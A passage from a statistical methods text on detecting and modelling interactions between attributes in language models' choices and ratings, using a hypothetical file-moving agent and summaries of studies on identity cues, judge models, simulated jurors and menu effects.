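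The researchers converted the plot summaries of the five films into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and scored each conversation by how far its list was from the neutral conversation's list. When a conversation hinted at two identities, this distance was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the distances for each identity alone. The mixed conversations contained as many cues for each identity as the single-identity ones, so having fewer cues per identity doesn't explain the shortfall.

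The mixed conversation's distance can be less than the sum of the single-identity distances even when the cues don't interact. Any change to a conversation may change some of the films. Suppose that this alone produces a baseline distance of 0.10 and that each identity adds another 0.10. Each single-identity conversation then scores 0.20 and the mixed one 0.30, which is 25% less than the sum of 0.40. The sum counts the baseline twice, so the shortfall overstates the interaction unless the analyst first subtracts the baseline from each distance. The limit of five films also reduces the effect a second cue can have, because a film that has already been replaced can't be replaced again.

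Yan and colleagues also tested for interactions more directly by counting how many of the films matched stereotypes of each identity. In Llama-3-8B, hinting that the user was Black instead of White raised the share of films with racial stereotypes by 26 percentage points when the user seemed female, but by only 10 when the user seemed male. Only 12 such interactions across all the main runs remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the pattern did not hold when the researchers pooled the models.

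Yan and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations. In one set of conversations with Llama-3-8B, the change caused by two identities was roughly 0.84 times the change from the race cues plus 0.80 times the change from the gender cues, with a sizeable remainder. The activations were closer to additive than the films were. This would fit a process in which the cues nearly add up internally and a final nonlinear step changes the result, as with the hidden memory scale that Loftus warned about. But they point out that the two measures aren't directly comparable, so where the departure from addition arises remains unclear.

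### Two instructions to a judge

A *judge model* scores the work of other models. Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026), in *PRISM*, measured how such a model responds to two instructions about what to value. They used Jev-1.13, which gives a probability to each of five score levels, so its average score can fall anywhere between 0 and 4. It scored 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. They instructed it to give more or less weight to two of six properties, which included length, formality and repetition.

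Let s₊₋ be a summary's score when the judge should give more weight to the first property and less to the second, and so on. The main effect of the first instruction and the interaction are

M = (s₊₊ + s₊₋ − s₋₊ − s₋₋) / 4

I = (s₊₊ − s₊₋ − s₋₊ + s₋₋) / 4

These are the same quantities as the coefficients with +1/−1 coding. Over all 15 pairs of properties, the typical interaction was 0.34 times as large as the typical main effect when the instructions said "more" or "less", and 0.30 times when they said "slightly more" or "slightly less". (The typical sizes are root mean squares, which give more influence to large values.)

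If the file-moving agent had a ratio of 0.34, its interaction between approval and reversibility would be about 0.28, since the coefficients for those attributes are 1.0 and 0.6, with a root mean square of 0.82. If the interaction is negative, making an option reversible adds 0.64 when the option is approved and 1.76 when it is not. The additive rule predicts that the agent will choose a slow, reversible option over a fast, irreversible one of equal cost 60% of the time. The true figure would be 46% when both are approved and 72% when neither is. An interaction of this relative size can change which option is favoured in a close choice, but it wouldn't matter much in a lopsided one.

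This calculation is only an illustration, because the experiment measured how instructions combine, not how attributes of an option combine. Each instruction also had a weaker effect when paired with another, about 63% of its separate effect with the standard wording and 81% with the milder one. An experimenter who measures a model's responses to "prefer cheap options" and "prefer fast options" separately shouldn't assume that both responses will be as strong when a user asks for both.

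Yamamoto and Kuroki found a much larger interaction involving order. They asked the judge to score all 16 summaries together and changed the order 32 times. A fixed advantage or disadvantage for each position explained only 2.7% of the variation caused by reordering, while interactions between the order and the particular summary explained another 93%. The position term in the conditional logit assumes a fixed advantage for each position, so it would correct very little in a task like this. A choice between two options leaves less room for such effects, but an experimenter can still check whether the advantage of coming first is constant by presenting every pair in both orders.

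### Simulated jurors

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) is the study whose outcome is closest to a choice. In it, 20 models played jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. Each juror had a background and an ideology, and picked a verdict from a list of possible charges or "not guilty". A legal expert rated each verdict's severity from 0 to 15. Adding a statement from the defendant did not change the severity of the verdict in 68% to 86% of cases, depending on the model.

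The additive version of the analysis is

reduction in severity = α + β₁ × emotional appeal + β₂ × remorse + β₃ × background fit

with each factor put on a common scale. A lawyer rated the emotional appeal and remorse of each statement from 1 to 5. Background fit is the juror's ideology score multiplied by a score for whether the defendant's background appeals more to liberals or to conservatives. It was the most consistent of the three factors, with a significant positive coefficient in a large majority of the models and a significant negative one in none.

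Because background fit is a product, even this "additive" model contains an interaction between the juror and the defendant. Wu compared two versions of each defendant, one that fitted a common stereotype and one that contradicted it. In nearly all the models, jurors whose ideology matched the stereotypical defendant's background gave that defendant a lighter verdict on average than the other version, and jurors with the opposite ideology gave a harsher one. The interaction is strong enough to reverse the effect of the defendant's background (a crossover), so no single part-worth for that background could predict the verdicts of both kinds of juror.

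Wu then added every product of the three factors. The interaction between emotional appeal and remorse was significant in eight of the 20 models, and positive in all eight, so a statement with both reduced severity by more than their separate effects would suggest. Only one model had a significant interaction between background fit and emotional appeal, and none had one between background fit and remorse. The three-way interaction was not significant in any model, but Wu reads its mostly positive sign as evidence that the three factors reinforce one another. All 20 models judged the same cases, so their agreement on the sign is weaker evidence than agreement across 20 separate experiments would be.

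The separate coefficients in the larger model are also easy to misread. For GPT-5.5 they are −2.8 for emotional appeal, −3.0 for remorse and +4.7 for the product of the two. As the formula is written, the coefficient for emotional appeal is its effect when remorse and background fit are both zero, but remorse ratings start at 1, so no statement in the data had zero remorse. Wu nevertheless concludes from such figures that emotion or remorse alone can backfire. Wu also did not vary emotion and remorse independently. A language model wrote each statement to suit the case, and the lawyer rated it afterwards, so some of the apparent interaction may come from differences between the cases.

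Wu compares the two models on which factors matter and in which direction. The comparison doesn't show how much more accurately the larger model would predict verdicts in new cases.

### Scales, choices and the safest combinations

Some of these interactions would disappear on a different scale.

| Study | What the models produced | Scale of the additive prediction | Effect of changing the scale |
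|---|---|---|---|
| Rahul and colleagues | Ratings of people | Questionnaire points | May remove weak interactions, but the main ones kept their direction in models for ordered categories |
| Yan and colleagues | Lists of films | Distance between lists | Could remove the shortfall if both cues have similar effects |
| Yamamoto and Kuroki | Scores for summaries | Points from 0 to 4 | Could remove a typical interaction, which is smaller than the main effects |
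| Wu | Verdicts | Severity from 0 to 15 | Cannot remove the reversal in average severity between the two kinds of juror |

To forecast percentages, we need the sizes of interactions on the log-odds scale, and we can't convert the sizes in these studies to that scale. The most direct evidence on choices is still that Freedman and Toni's additive and pattern-by-pattern rules were about equally accurate, which doesn't show whether levels that both options share matter.

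The ratings of people do suggest which combinations are at most risk. In their sample, Rahul and colleagues gave each economic class an equal number of people, so the classes are comparable. This is how many of the 13 open models showed an interaction between each class and "heterosexual":

| Economic class | Separate items | Trait scores |
|---|---|---|
| Poor working class | 13 | 11 |
| Lower middle class | 11 | 6 |
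| Middle class | 9 | 2 |
| Upper middle class | 7 | 2 |
| Rich | 9 | 3 |
| Ultra rich | 13 | 8 |

The additive prediction failed most often at the two ends, as we would expect if the effect of orientation changes steadily with class. An average effect is then roughly right in the middle and wrong in opposite directions at the extremes. The small interaction between neighbouring levels of age and class is consistent with this. An additive rule is therefore probably safest for options with moderate levels and for attributes that describe unrelated qualities. It is less safe when two attributes affect the same judgement, as gender identity and orientation did here, or when one of them describes the person for whom the model is choosing. If a suite has only two levels per attribute, all its profiles are at the extremes.

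None of the four studies varied whether an action was permitted or how much harm it could do, the attributes most likely to change how much the others matter. In Mao and Zhao's experiment, GPT-4 rejected almost all applicants with an unauthorised entry, which hints at such an interaction, but a very large part-worth would produce the same pattern without one. A trained rule against irreversible steps without approval would create an interaction as large as its main effects, making the ratio of interaction to main effects about three times what Yamamoto and Kuroki measured.

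## Finding and modelling interactions with few extra tests

An experimenter can often find a harmful interaction without testing every combination. The work takes six steps:

1. Fit the additive rule to part of the suite.
2. Use it to predict choices between profiles reserved for this test.
3. If the predictions fail, look for interactions that would explain the failure.
4. Add profiles for which the remaining explanations predict different choices.
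5. Refit the rule with the interaction included.
6. Test the new rule on profiles that played no part in the earlier steps.

### The six steps on the file-moving agent

Suppose again that the agent's utility is 0.4T + 1.0P + 0.3C + 0.6R − 0.5PR, but the experimenter doesn't know about the last term. They fit the additive rule to pairs from the half fraction with R = T×P×C, including many pairs that differ in only one of approval and reversibility. Assume they estimate the four main coefficients correctly, each with a standard error of 0.1.

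The two reserved profiles are both unapproved and expensive. One is slow and reversible, the other fast and irreversible. The additive rule predicts that the agent will pick the reversible one 60% of the time, but it does so in 32 of 40 answers, or 80%. In log-odds, the gap between 80% and 60% is about 1.0. Its standard error is about 0.49, which combines the noise in the 40 answers with the error in the two coefficients. A gap of two standard errors is enough to justify a search. (In a suite this small, the reserved answers would also show which interaction is responsible. A larger suite has too many candidates for that, so here they serve only as a warning.)

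The experimenter now adds interactions to the model for the half fraction. The six two-way interactions share three columns in pairs, so the experimenter can estimate only the sum of each pair. Two of the sums are near zero, although either could contain two opposite interactions that cancel out. The third sum, speed × cost plus approval × reversibility, is −0.5.

Testing one more profile, such as V (fast, approved, cheap and irreversible), can show which of the two interactions is real. The additive rule gives V a utility of 1.1. If speed and cost interact, V's utility is 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6, because T×C is +1 for V. If approval and reversibility interact, it is 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6, because P×R is −1.

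The experimenter can't observe a utility directly, so V needs an opponent.

| Opponent of V | V's share if speed and cost interact | V's share if approval and reversibility interact | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, approved, dear, irreversible (already tested) | 40% | 65% | about 45 |
| Y: slow, approved, cheap, reversible (new) | 20% | 65% | 13 |

The last column gives the number of answers needed to keep the risk of picking the wrong explanation at about 5%, whichever explanation is true. With Y as the opponent, the rule is to conclude that approval and reversibility are responsible if V wins at least six of the 13 choices. Y separates the explanations better because its utility also depends on which one is true, and changes in the opposite direction to V's, from 2.0 to 1.0. If the interaction were −0.25 instead of −0.5, about 45 answers would be needed instead of 13.

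These numbers treat the other coefficients as known and assume that only one of the two interactions exists. If both exist at −0.25 each, V beats Y 40% of the time, and the experimenter needs more answers to detect this. It's therefore safer to refit all the coefficients together, with both interactions in the model, than to apply the rule of six. The answers should also come from several wordings, since 13 answers to one prompt might reflect an odd phrase in that prompt.

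Once the refit has identified an interaction between approval and reversibility, a choice between two new profiles can test it. Both are approved and expensive, but one is fast and reversible and the other is slow and irreversible. The additive rule predicts that the model will choose the fast one 88% of the time, and the refitted rule predicts 73%. A hundred answers give a 95% interval of about nine percentage points on either side, enough to tell which prediction is closer.

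### Likelihood-ratio tests

A *likelihood-ratio test* shows whether a larger model fits better than we would expect by chance. The statistic is

LR = 2 × (log-likelihood of the larger model − log-likelihood of the smaller model)

If the extra coefficients are really zero and the answers are independent, LR follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per extra coefficient. With one extra coefficient, LR exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

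An experimenter who can name the suspected interaction in advance needs only two questions. One offers two approved options that differ only in reversibility, and the other offers two unapproved options that differ in the same way. Suppose each question gets 100 answers, and the agent picks the reversible option 55 times when both are approved and 90 times when neither is. The additive model must predict the same share for both questions, 72.5%, and its log-likelihood is −117.6. A model with the interaction can predict 55% and 90%, and its log-likelihood is −101.3. LR is therefore 32.6, far above 3.84. With 20 answers per question and the same shares, LR would be 6.5, which is still significant. But because shares vary from sample to sample, the experimenter needs about 30 answers per question for an 80% chance of detecting this interaction.

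When no particular interaction is suspected, the larger model can give every question its own share. With the 28 pairs in the half fraction and four main coefficients, this adds 24 degrees of freedom and raises the 5% threshold to 36.4. This *lack-of-fit test* can detect any kind of departure from the additive rule. But because it allows for 24 possible departures, it needs nearly three times as many answers to detect a single interaction as a test aimed at that interaction does.

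### Fold-over runs

A *fold-over* is a second set of profiles made by reversing signs in the original set. *Improving fractional factorial design resolution*, from the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, recommends fold-overs to raise a design's resolution and partial fold-overs to break specific aliases.

Adding the mirror image of each profile, with the sign of every attribute reversed, separates main effects from two-way interactions. According to *Powerful Foldover Designs* (Stallrich, Singh and colleagues, 2025), it also separates main effects from quadratic effects, which occur when a middle level's appeal is not halfway between that of its neighbours. But it can't separate two-way interactions from each other, because a profile and its mirror image have the same two-way products. It adds nothing to the agent's half fraction, which already contains the mirror image of every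 profile.

Reversing only the reversibility attribute does separate the aliased interactions. The new profiles follow the rule R = −T×P×C, so they are exactly the eight missing from the half fraction. P×R changes sign and T×C doesn't, so the two are no longer aliased. The other two aliased pairs also separate, because each has one interaction that includes reversibility. In larger designs, reversing one attribute separates only the pairs in which exactly one interaction includes it, so two aliased interactions that both leave it out stay aliased.

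The agent's experimenter doesn't need all eight new profiles. If there are no three-way interactions, the four approved ones are enough. Comparing them with each other gives three new differences in utility, enough for the three aliased pairs. For example, if b(TC) is the coefficient of the interaction between speed and cost, and so on, the log-odds of V over Y are

2(t − r) + 2(b(TC) − b(PR)) + 2(b(TP) − b(CR))

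The half fraction already gives t, r and the sum of the two coefficients in each aliased pair. Comparing V with the other two new approved profiles gives two more equations. Together, the three equations give the difference between the coefficients in each pair, which can be combined with the sum to find each coefficient. This takes 12 profiles in total, one more than the minimum for ten effects.

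### Why interactions need more data

In a balanced suite coded +1 and −1, an interaction coefficient can be estimated as precisely as a main-effect coefficient from the same number of answers. Interactions need more data mainly because they are smaller, and the number of answers needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. In Yamamoto and Kuroki's experiment with a judge model, the typical interaction was 0.34 times as large as the typical main effect, so detecting it would take nearly nine times as many answers.

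The comparison looks worse when we describe an interaction as the gap between two conditional effects. Suppose that making an option reversible adds 1.5 to its utility without approval and 0.9 with it. The average effect is 1.2, and the gap is 0.6, half as large. Each conditional effect is estimated from half the data, and subtracting one from the other combines their errors, so the gap has twice the standard error of the average. Estimating the gap as precisely relative to its size therefore requires 16 times as many answers.

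Testing many possible interactions adds to the problem. Six attributes with four levels each have 135 interaction coefficients. If all of them are zero and each is tested at the 5% level, about seven will look significant by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 3.56. The experimenter then needs about 2.5 times as many answers to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given interaction. Testing the 15 pairs of attributes instead, with nine coefficients in each test, requires a milder correction. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure is even less strict, because it limits the expected share of false findings among the interactions it flags, rather than the chance of any false finding.

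Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments*, compared several such methods on simulated choices. They tested interactions between an attribute and a context that both options shared, as when reversibility matters less for files that have backups. Each simulation had 16,000 choices, with 15% of them flipped at random. Uncorrected regression missed the fewest real interactions but raised the most false alarms. A Bonferroni correction and the researchers' own neural method best balanced these two errors. When 95% of the possible interactions were zero, every method missed a larger share of the real ones. HierNet, a regression that shrinks interactions, missed the most but was among the best at predicting new choices, so a model that predicts well on average can still be a poor guide to which attributes interact.

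### A randomisation test

Corrections don't help if the individual p-values are wrong, which can happen when a logistic regression has many coefficients for the amount of data. Ham, Imai and Janson warn in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* that adding all the two-way interactions can easily cause this. Their alternative uses the fact that the experimenter assigned the levels at random. To test whether speed matters to the agent:

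1. Calculate a statistic that grows when speed affects the choices, either directly or through interactions.
2. Keep the agent's answers and all the other attributes, but draw new random speeds for every option.
3. Recalculate the statistic, and repeat this B times.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of redraws with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

If speed has no influence of any kind, the real speeds are one more random draw, so the p-value is valid for any sample size and any statistic. If the design forbids some combinations, the redraws must exclude them too. Ham and his co-authors use HierNet for the statistic. In their simulations with 3,000 choices, when interactions made up about 30% of the variance, this test was about 20 percentage points more likely to detect an attribute's influence than a test of its average effect. Without interactions, it was about three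 points less likely.

In another experiment, 1,396 Americans each chose between two immigrants five times. The original analysis of average effects found little evidence of a penalty specific to Mexicans. The randomisation test found a difference between Mexican and European immigrants, though its p-value of 0.042 was only just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

This test would suit the agent that prefers fast transfers when they are reversible and slow ones when they are not, since speed has no average effect on its choices. But redrawing the speeds removes speed's main effect along with its interactions, so a significant result doesn't show that speed interacts with another attribute. A test for interactions alone has to keep the main effects in the simulated data, as Rahul and colleagues' audit of ratings does.

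### Models that allow interactions

Instead of testing interactions one by one, the analyst can fit all the two-way terms and penalise them. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, did this with language models' judgements on questions such as whether to approve a loan. They described each case by a set of yes-or-no factors and asked the model how likely an outcome was, on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". They tested every combination if there were at most 256, and otherwise a random 256. The fitted log-odds are

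α + Σ βⱼfⱼ + Σ γᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ

where fⱼ is 1 if factor j is present and 0 if not. The fitting procedure minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the interactions alone:

λ₁ Σ |γᵢⱼ| + λ₂ Σ γᵢⱼ²

Penalizing the absolute values of the interaction estimates sets small ones to exactly zero, and penalizing their squares keeps the estimates stable when interactions overlap. In one loan example, stable employment and an acceptable level of debt had a positive interaction of 0.62.

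Removing the interactions lowered average accuracy on five datasets by 1.9 percentage points for Qwen-3-4B, 2.5 for Qwen-3-8B and 7.6 for Qwen-3-32B. Nearly half of the drop for Qwen-3-32B came from one dataset, on stock prices. Accuracy here is how often the answers matched the datasets' labels, such as whether a share price rose, not how well the formula predicts the language model's own judgements. The figures therefore aren't comparable with Freedman and Toni's results, where a rule that could capture some interactions gained only 0.17 points.

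A penalty also can't separate aliased interactions. In the agent's half fraction, T×C and P×R have identical columns, so the squared part of the penalty is smallest when their coefficients split the −0.5 equally, at −0.25 each if we ignore shrinkage. In the eight untested profiles, the two products have opposite signs, so their terms cancel and the penalised model makes the same predictions as the additive rule.

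Another way to limit the search is to consider an interaction only if its attributes have main effects. This relies on heredity, which earlier evidence supports mostly for engineering experiments. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for it in AI models. They hid random sets of words or image patches and recorded how the output changed. For each of the strongest effects, they checked whether the effects of the same features with one removed were also among the strongest. On average, more than 80% were. Their measure counts single-feature effects as successes almost automatically, so the rate for interactions alone is lower. The two models were also small, and their tasks, classifying film reviews and matching captions to images, are very different from an agent choosing between options. Even so, using the pattern let them find interactions with about a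 tenth of the queries an earlier method needed.

The *strong* version of the rule requires both attributes to have main effects, while the *weak* version requires only one. The strong version excludes the interaction for the agent that prefers speed only for reversible transfers, because speed has no main effect. The weak version allows it, because the agent generally prefers reversible transfers. Both versions exclude the interaction for a diner whose only preference is for different dishes on two nights, because neither night's dish has a main effect. An analyst who uses heredity should therefore add interactions that are plausible for other reasons, such as one between approval and reversibility.

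### Neural models

Neural networks can learn interactions without a list of candidate interactions. *ConjointNet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two designs on people's choices. One compresses the descriptions of the options and predicts the choice from the compressed version. The other adds a learned nonlinear term to an ordinary sum of part-worths.

| Choices | Additive accuracy | ConjointNet accuracy | Additive AUC | ConjointNet AUC |
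|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas for self-driving cars | 71.9% | 78.9% | 0.779 | 0.850 |
| Cars to buy | 61.8% | 68.8% | 0.659 | 0.661 |

AUC measures how well a model ranks cases from least to most likely, regardless of the cut-off used to turn its scores into predictions. It hardly changed for the car purchases, so the seven-point gain in accuracy probably comes from a better cut-off rather than a better model of preferences. The gain on the moral dilemmas is more convincing, but the network had over 15 million of them, far more data than most suites can provide. The additive baseline had no interaction terms, so the comparison doesn't show whether a few pairwise terms would have done as well. When He and colleagues replaced their pairwise formula with a small neural network, accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

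With less data, the best model to use depends on how the chooser decides. Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, simulated choosers that followed five different rules, fitted four kinds of model, and found that no model was best for every rule. For choosers that decided by the most important attribute on which the options differed noticeably, a neural network fitted best with 300 training choices. With 10 to 100 choices, an additive model with a separate curve for each attribute fitted best, although the rule is not additive. They also fitted models to 822 people's choices between energy policies, separately for each person, using ten choices to fit and six to test. The ordinary logit and the neural network most often predicted at least five of the six correctly, but 78% of the logit fits gave at least one choice a probability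 of 0 or 1, a sign of separation.

### Predictions where there are no data

A flexible model's predictions for combinations missing from the data are still guesses. Suppose the experimenter holds the other attributes constant and never shows the agent an option that is both unapproved and irreversible. If we set the true utility of that missing combination to 0, the true utilities of the others are 2.2 for reversible only, 3.0 for approved only and 3.2 for both.

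An additive rule fits these three values perfectly and predicts 2.0 for the missing combination. A decision tree that splits on approval predicts 2.2, the value of the only unapproved option in the data. A neural network could fit the three known values and still predict almost any value for the fourth, depending on its design and starting point. A Gaussian process, one of the models that Cao and her co-authors tested, typically moves back towards a 50% prediction far from the data. None of these predictions is evidence about the agent, and a good score on held-out choices among the three known combinations wouldn't reveal an error in the prediction for the missing one.

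However, disagreement between models is useful for choosing which pairs to test next. If an additive rule, a pairwise model and a neural network fit the tested choices about equally well but predict different choices for a new pair, the agent's choice on that pair will rule out at least one of them. Agreement is less informative because models can agree and still be wrong, as the additive rule and the tree do here when they give similar values.

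### Budgets for six attributes with four levels

The cost of a suite depends on how many coefficients it has to estimate. Suppose that the experimenter draws pairs at random from all 4,096 profiles and that the options are evenly matched. We can code each four-level attribute as three columns of +1 and −1. Every column, and every product of columns from different attributes, then differs in half of the pairs, so N answers give each coefficient a variance of about 2/N. A new pair also differs in half of the p columns, and each of these adds 4 × 2/N to the variance of the predicted log-odds. The typical standard error of a prediction is therefore

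SE = √(4p/N)

The last column of the table gives the number of answers needed for a standard error of 0.2, which for an evenly matched pair means a 95% interval from about 40% to 60%.

| Model | Coefficients | Fewest distinct profiles | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 18 | 19 | 1,800 |
| Additive, plus interactions for two chosen pairs of attributes | 36 | 37 | 3,600 |
| All two-way interactions | 153 | 154 | 15,300 |
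| A separate utility for every profile | 4,095 | 4,096 | 409,500 |

These numbers are best cases. They could easily double with lopsided choices, which carry less information. The reserved and fresh tests also need a few hundred more answers.

The 1,800 answers budgeted for the additive model are also enough to search for large interactions, as long as the pairs are random. Each coefficient then has a standard error of about 0.033. With a Bonferroni correction for 135 tests, the experimenter has an 80% chance of detecting an interaction coefficient of 0.15. Using the same 1,800 answers on 32 fixed profiles would estimate the part-worths well but leave most interactions aliased.

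Keeping all 153 coefficients after such a search would make predictions worse if most interactions are negligible. With 1,800 answers, the standard error of a prediction would be 0.58, and the interval for an evenly matched pair would run from 24% to 76%. Under the same assumptions, including a coefficient improves predictions on average only if its true size exceeds its standard error. The experimenter can therefore start with 1,800 random pairs, keep the interactions that stand out, and use the next 1,800 answers mainly for pairs that help estimate them.

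## Prediction for new levels, larger menus and real tasks

So far, every new option has been a new combination of tested levels, offered in a choice between two options. In real use, an agent may also face an untested price, a menu of ten options, or a task with no menu. Part-worths can still help predict what it does, but each case requires an extra assumption.

### New levels

Suppose the file-moving agent's suite used two costs, $100 and $400, and going from the lower to the higher reduces an option's utility by 0.6. To score any other cost, the analyst has to draw a curve through these two points, usually a straight line or a logarithm.

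| Cost of the new option | Change in utility from $100, straight line | Change in utility from $100, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| $1,600 | −3.0 | −1.2 |

Between the tested levels, the straight line and the logarithm make similar predictions. If two options differ only in cost, $200 against $100, the straight line predicts that the agent will pick the more expensive one 45% of the time, and the logarithm predicts 43%. Beyond the tested levels, they can differ on which option the agent will pick more often. If an approved option costs $1,600 and an unapproved one costs $100, the straight line predicts that the agent will pick the approved option 27% of the time, and the logarithm predicts 69%.

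The analyst can't assume a standard curve, because in Kireyev's hotel data a straight line fitted better for ten models and a logarithm for another ten. Distinguishing the two curves would take about 15 answers to a question about the $1,600 option, but more than 4,000 to one about the $200 option. It therefore helps to include the most extreme values that the agent is likely to meet.

Interpolation also assumes that utility changes smoothly. An agent with a budget of $300 might treat $290 and $310 very differently, and a suite with only two costs can't show where the jump is. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) describes a finer design that multiplies the price of the better of two products by each of ten factors between 1 and 2, without changing its description.

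The part-worth of a new category can't be read off a fitted curve. If the suite tested only "approved by the user" and "not approved", it has no part-worth for "approved by the user's manager". The analyst may be willing to assume that the new part-worth lies between the two old ones. Under that assumption, in the choice between option A (slow, approved, expensive and reversible) and option B (fast, not approved, cheap and reversible), replacing the user's approval of A with the manager's gives A a predicted share of anywhere from 20% to 65%. A category with no natural order, such as a new cloud provider, has no such bounds. The analyst can only test it or, as McFadden's team did with the unbuilt railway, describe it by features that the suite did vary.

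### New attributes

An attribute that never varied in the suite has no estimated effect, because its contribution cancelled out in every pair. If two new options differ on that attribute, the prediction omits its effect, whose size and sign are unknown.

If the new options share a new level of that attribute, that level's part-worth still cancels, but the weights of the other attributes may change. Suppose that the suite used only files without backups, and that the reversibility coefficient is 0.6 for those files but 0.1 for files with backups. From the suite, the analyst predicts that the agent will pick a fast, irreversible option over a slow, reversible one of equal cost and approval 40% of the time, but with backups the agent picks it 65% of the time. The analyst can check for such a change by repeating a few of the suite's questions with backups in both options and comparing the choice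 shares.

### Larger menus

For any two options on a menu, the logit formula gives

P(A) / P(B) = exp(U(A)) / exp(U(B))

The odds of choosing A over B therefore don't depend on the other options in the menu, a property called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. It allows an analyst to fit part-worths to choices between pairs of options and then predict choices from menus of any size.

Option A has a utility of 0.9 and option B has a utility of 0.3, so the agent picks A 65% of the time. If the menu also includes an exact copy of B, the logit predicts that A's share will fall to 48%, with 26% for each of the other two. With ten identical Bs in total, A's predicted share would be 15%. But an agent that recognises the copies as the same way of moving the files would still pick A 65% of the time and divide the remaining 35% among the copies. Transport planners call this the red bus/blue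 bus problem, because painting half the buses another colour shouldn't change how many people drive.

A new option that merely resembles B can also take most of its share from B, which is the *similarity effect*. In the *attraction effect*, adding an option that is clearly worse than B, but not clearly worse than A, makes people choose B more often. Option D, which is fast, not approved, expensive and reversible, is such a decoy. It costs more than B and is equal on the rest, but it is faster than A. D has a utility of −0.3, so the logit predicts that adding it will lower B's share from 35% to 30%. No part-worths could make the logit predict a rise, because in that formula a new option always takes some share from every other option.

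In the *compromise effect*, an option's share of choices rises when it becomes the middle one. For example, someone might choose a moderately fast, moderately expensive transfer more often once the menu also includes a very fast, very expensive one.

*DeepHalo* (2026) represents these effects by letting an option's utility depend on the rest of the menu:

U(j on this menu) = u(j) + the sum of v(j; k) over the other options k + the sum of v(j; k, l) over pairs of other options + …

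A positive v(B; D) produces the attraction effect, a negative one produces the similarity effect, and a positive v(j; k, l) for two extreme options k and l produces the compromise effect. If v(B; D) is 0.8 and the other terms are zero, adding D to the menu raises B's share to 48% and lowers A's to 40%.

An experimenter who has asked only about pairs can't estimate these terms separately, because each option has had just one competitor at a time. There are also many of them, including 240 of the form v(j; k) for sixteen profiles. It is usually easier to fit the part-worths to menus of the size the agent will face, as Besbes and colleagues did with eight products. The position terms also have to be estimated from menus of that size, since a pair has no third position.

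To test independence directly, the experimenter can ask the model to choose between A and B, then among A, B and D, and compare A's share of the answers that chose A or B. Detecting a shift of 0.5 in log-odds with 80% probability takes about 300 A-or-B answers to each question, and a shift of 0.2 takes about 1,700. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a variant for language models that judge other models' responses. It replaces the third response and checks whether the judge's ranking of the first two reverses.

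### Menu effects in language models

Language models show several of the context effects found in people. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters and found a consistent attraction effect in both, even when the prompt warned against it. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, found similarity, attraction and compromise effects in several GPT models, but their abstract doesn't report effect sizes. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (2022) reports that recent research has raised doubts about how widely the attraction effect occurs in people, so human results may not be a good guide to effect sizes either.

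The most careful measurement uses tasks with correct answers. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied Jev-1.13.0, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The options were topic labels for short texts, such as messages to a bank. For each text, they measured how much adding a third label changed the log-odds between the correct label and its strongest competitor. They repeated every question to subtract the shifts due to noise.

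In the two main datasets, every kind of added label shifted the log-odds between the two labels being compared, typically by 0.20 to 0.52. The analysis covers texts where both labels had a real chance of being chosen. A shift of 0.20 raises a 50% probability to 55%, and a shift of 0.52 raises it to 63%. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, shifted the log-odds by 0.20 or more. One added label had a larger effect, 0.70 to 1.10, in Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model that reads all the labels in its prompt.

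When the added label was a paraphrase of the wrong answer, Jev's average probability for the correct answer fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas the logit predicts a fall to about 49%. The paraphrase's probability came from the original wording, but it received only about a third of their joint probability rather than half. Labels that merely resembled the wrong answer also reduced that answer's probability, a similarity effect. Rajput and colleagues found no sign of attraction.

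The distortion grew with the size of the menu. When unrelated labels were used as padding, the typical shift was 0.26 for four options, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. The choices themselves were less affected. Adding one ordinary label changed Jev's top answer in 5% to 6% of the banking messages and left its accuracy almost unchanged. A third option is therefore less of a problem for an analyst who needs only the top answer than for one who needs the percentages.

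Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost entirely removed the dependence on the menu. But picking the option with the highest "yes" probability gave the correct answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking Jev to choose from the list. If an agent will choose from lists, testing it with separate yes-or-no questions would give more stable results but could predict the wrong behaviour.

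A classification task has a correct answer and no trade-offs between attributes, so these sizes may not apply to an agent that weighs cost against approval. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), all eight models compared had less stable choices on legal questions with 32 options than on those with four. Jev's choices changed about 21% of the time with four options and 68% to 74% of the time with 32. The 32-option questions were different from the four-option ones, so the longer menus may not be the only cause.

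The most relevant test of attributes on a larger menu used shopping agents. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) extended an experiment on pairs of products to sets of three, and the main results held. Having the highest rating raised a product's chance of purchase by 74 to 98 percentage points across six models, and being the cheapest raised it by 42 to 57. The direction of an attribute's effect may stay the same on a larger menu even if the exact odds change.

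### Hotel rooms under different prompts

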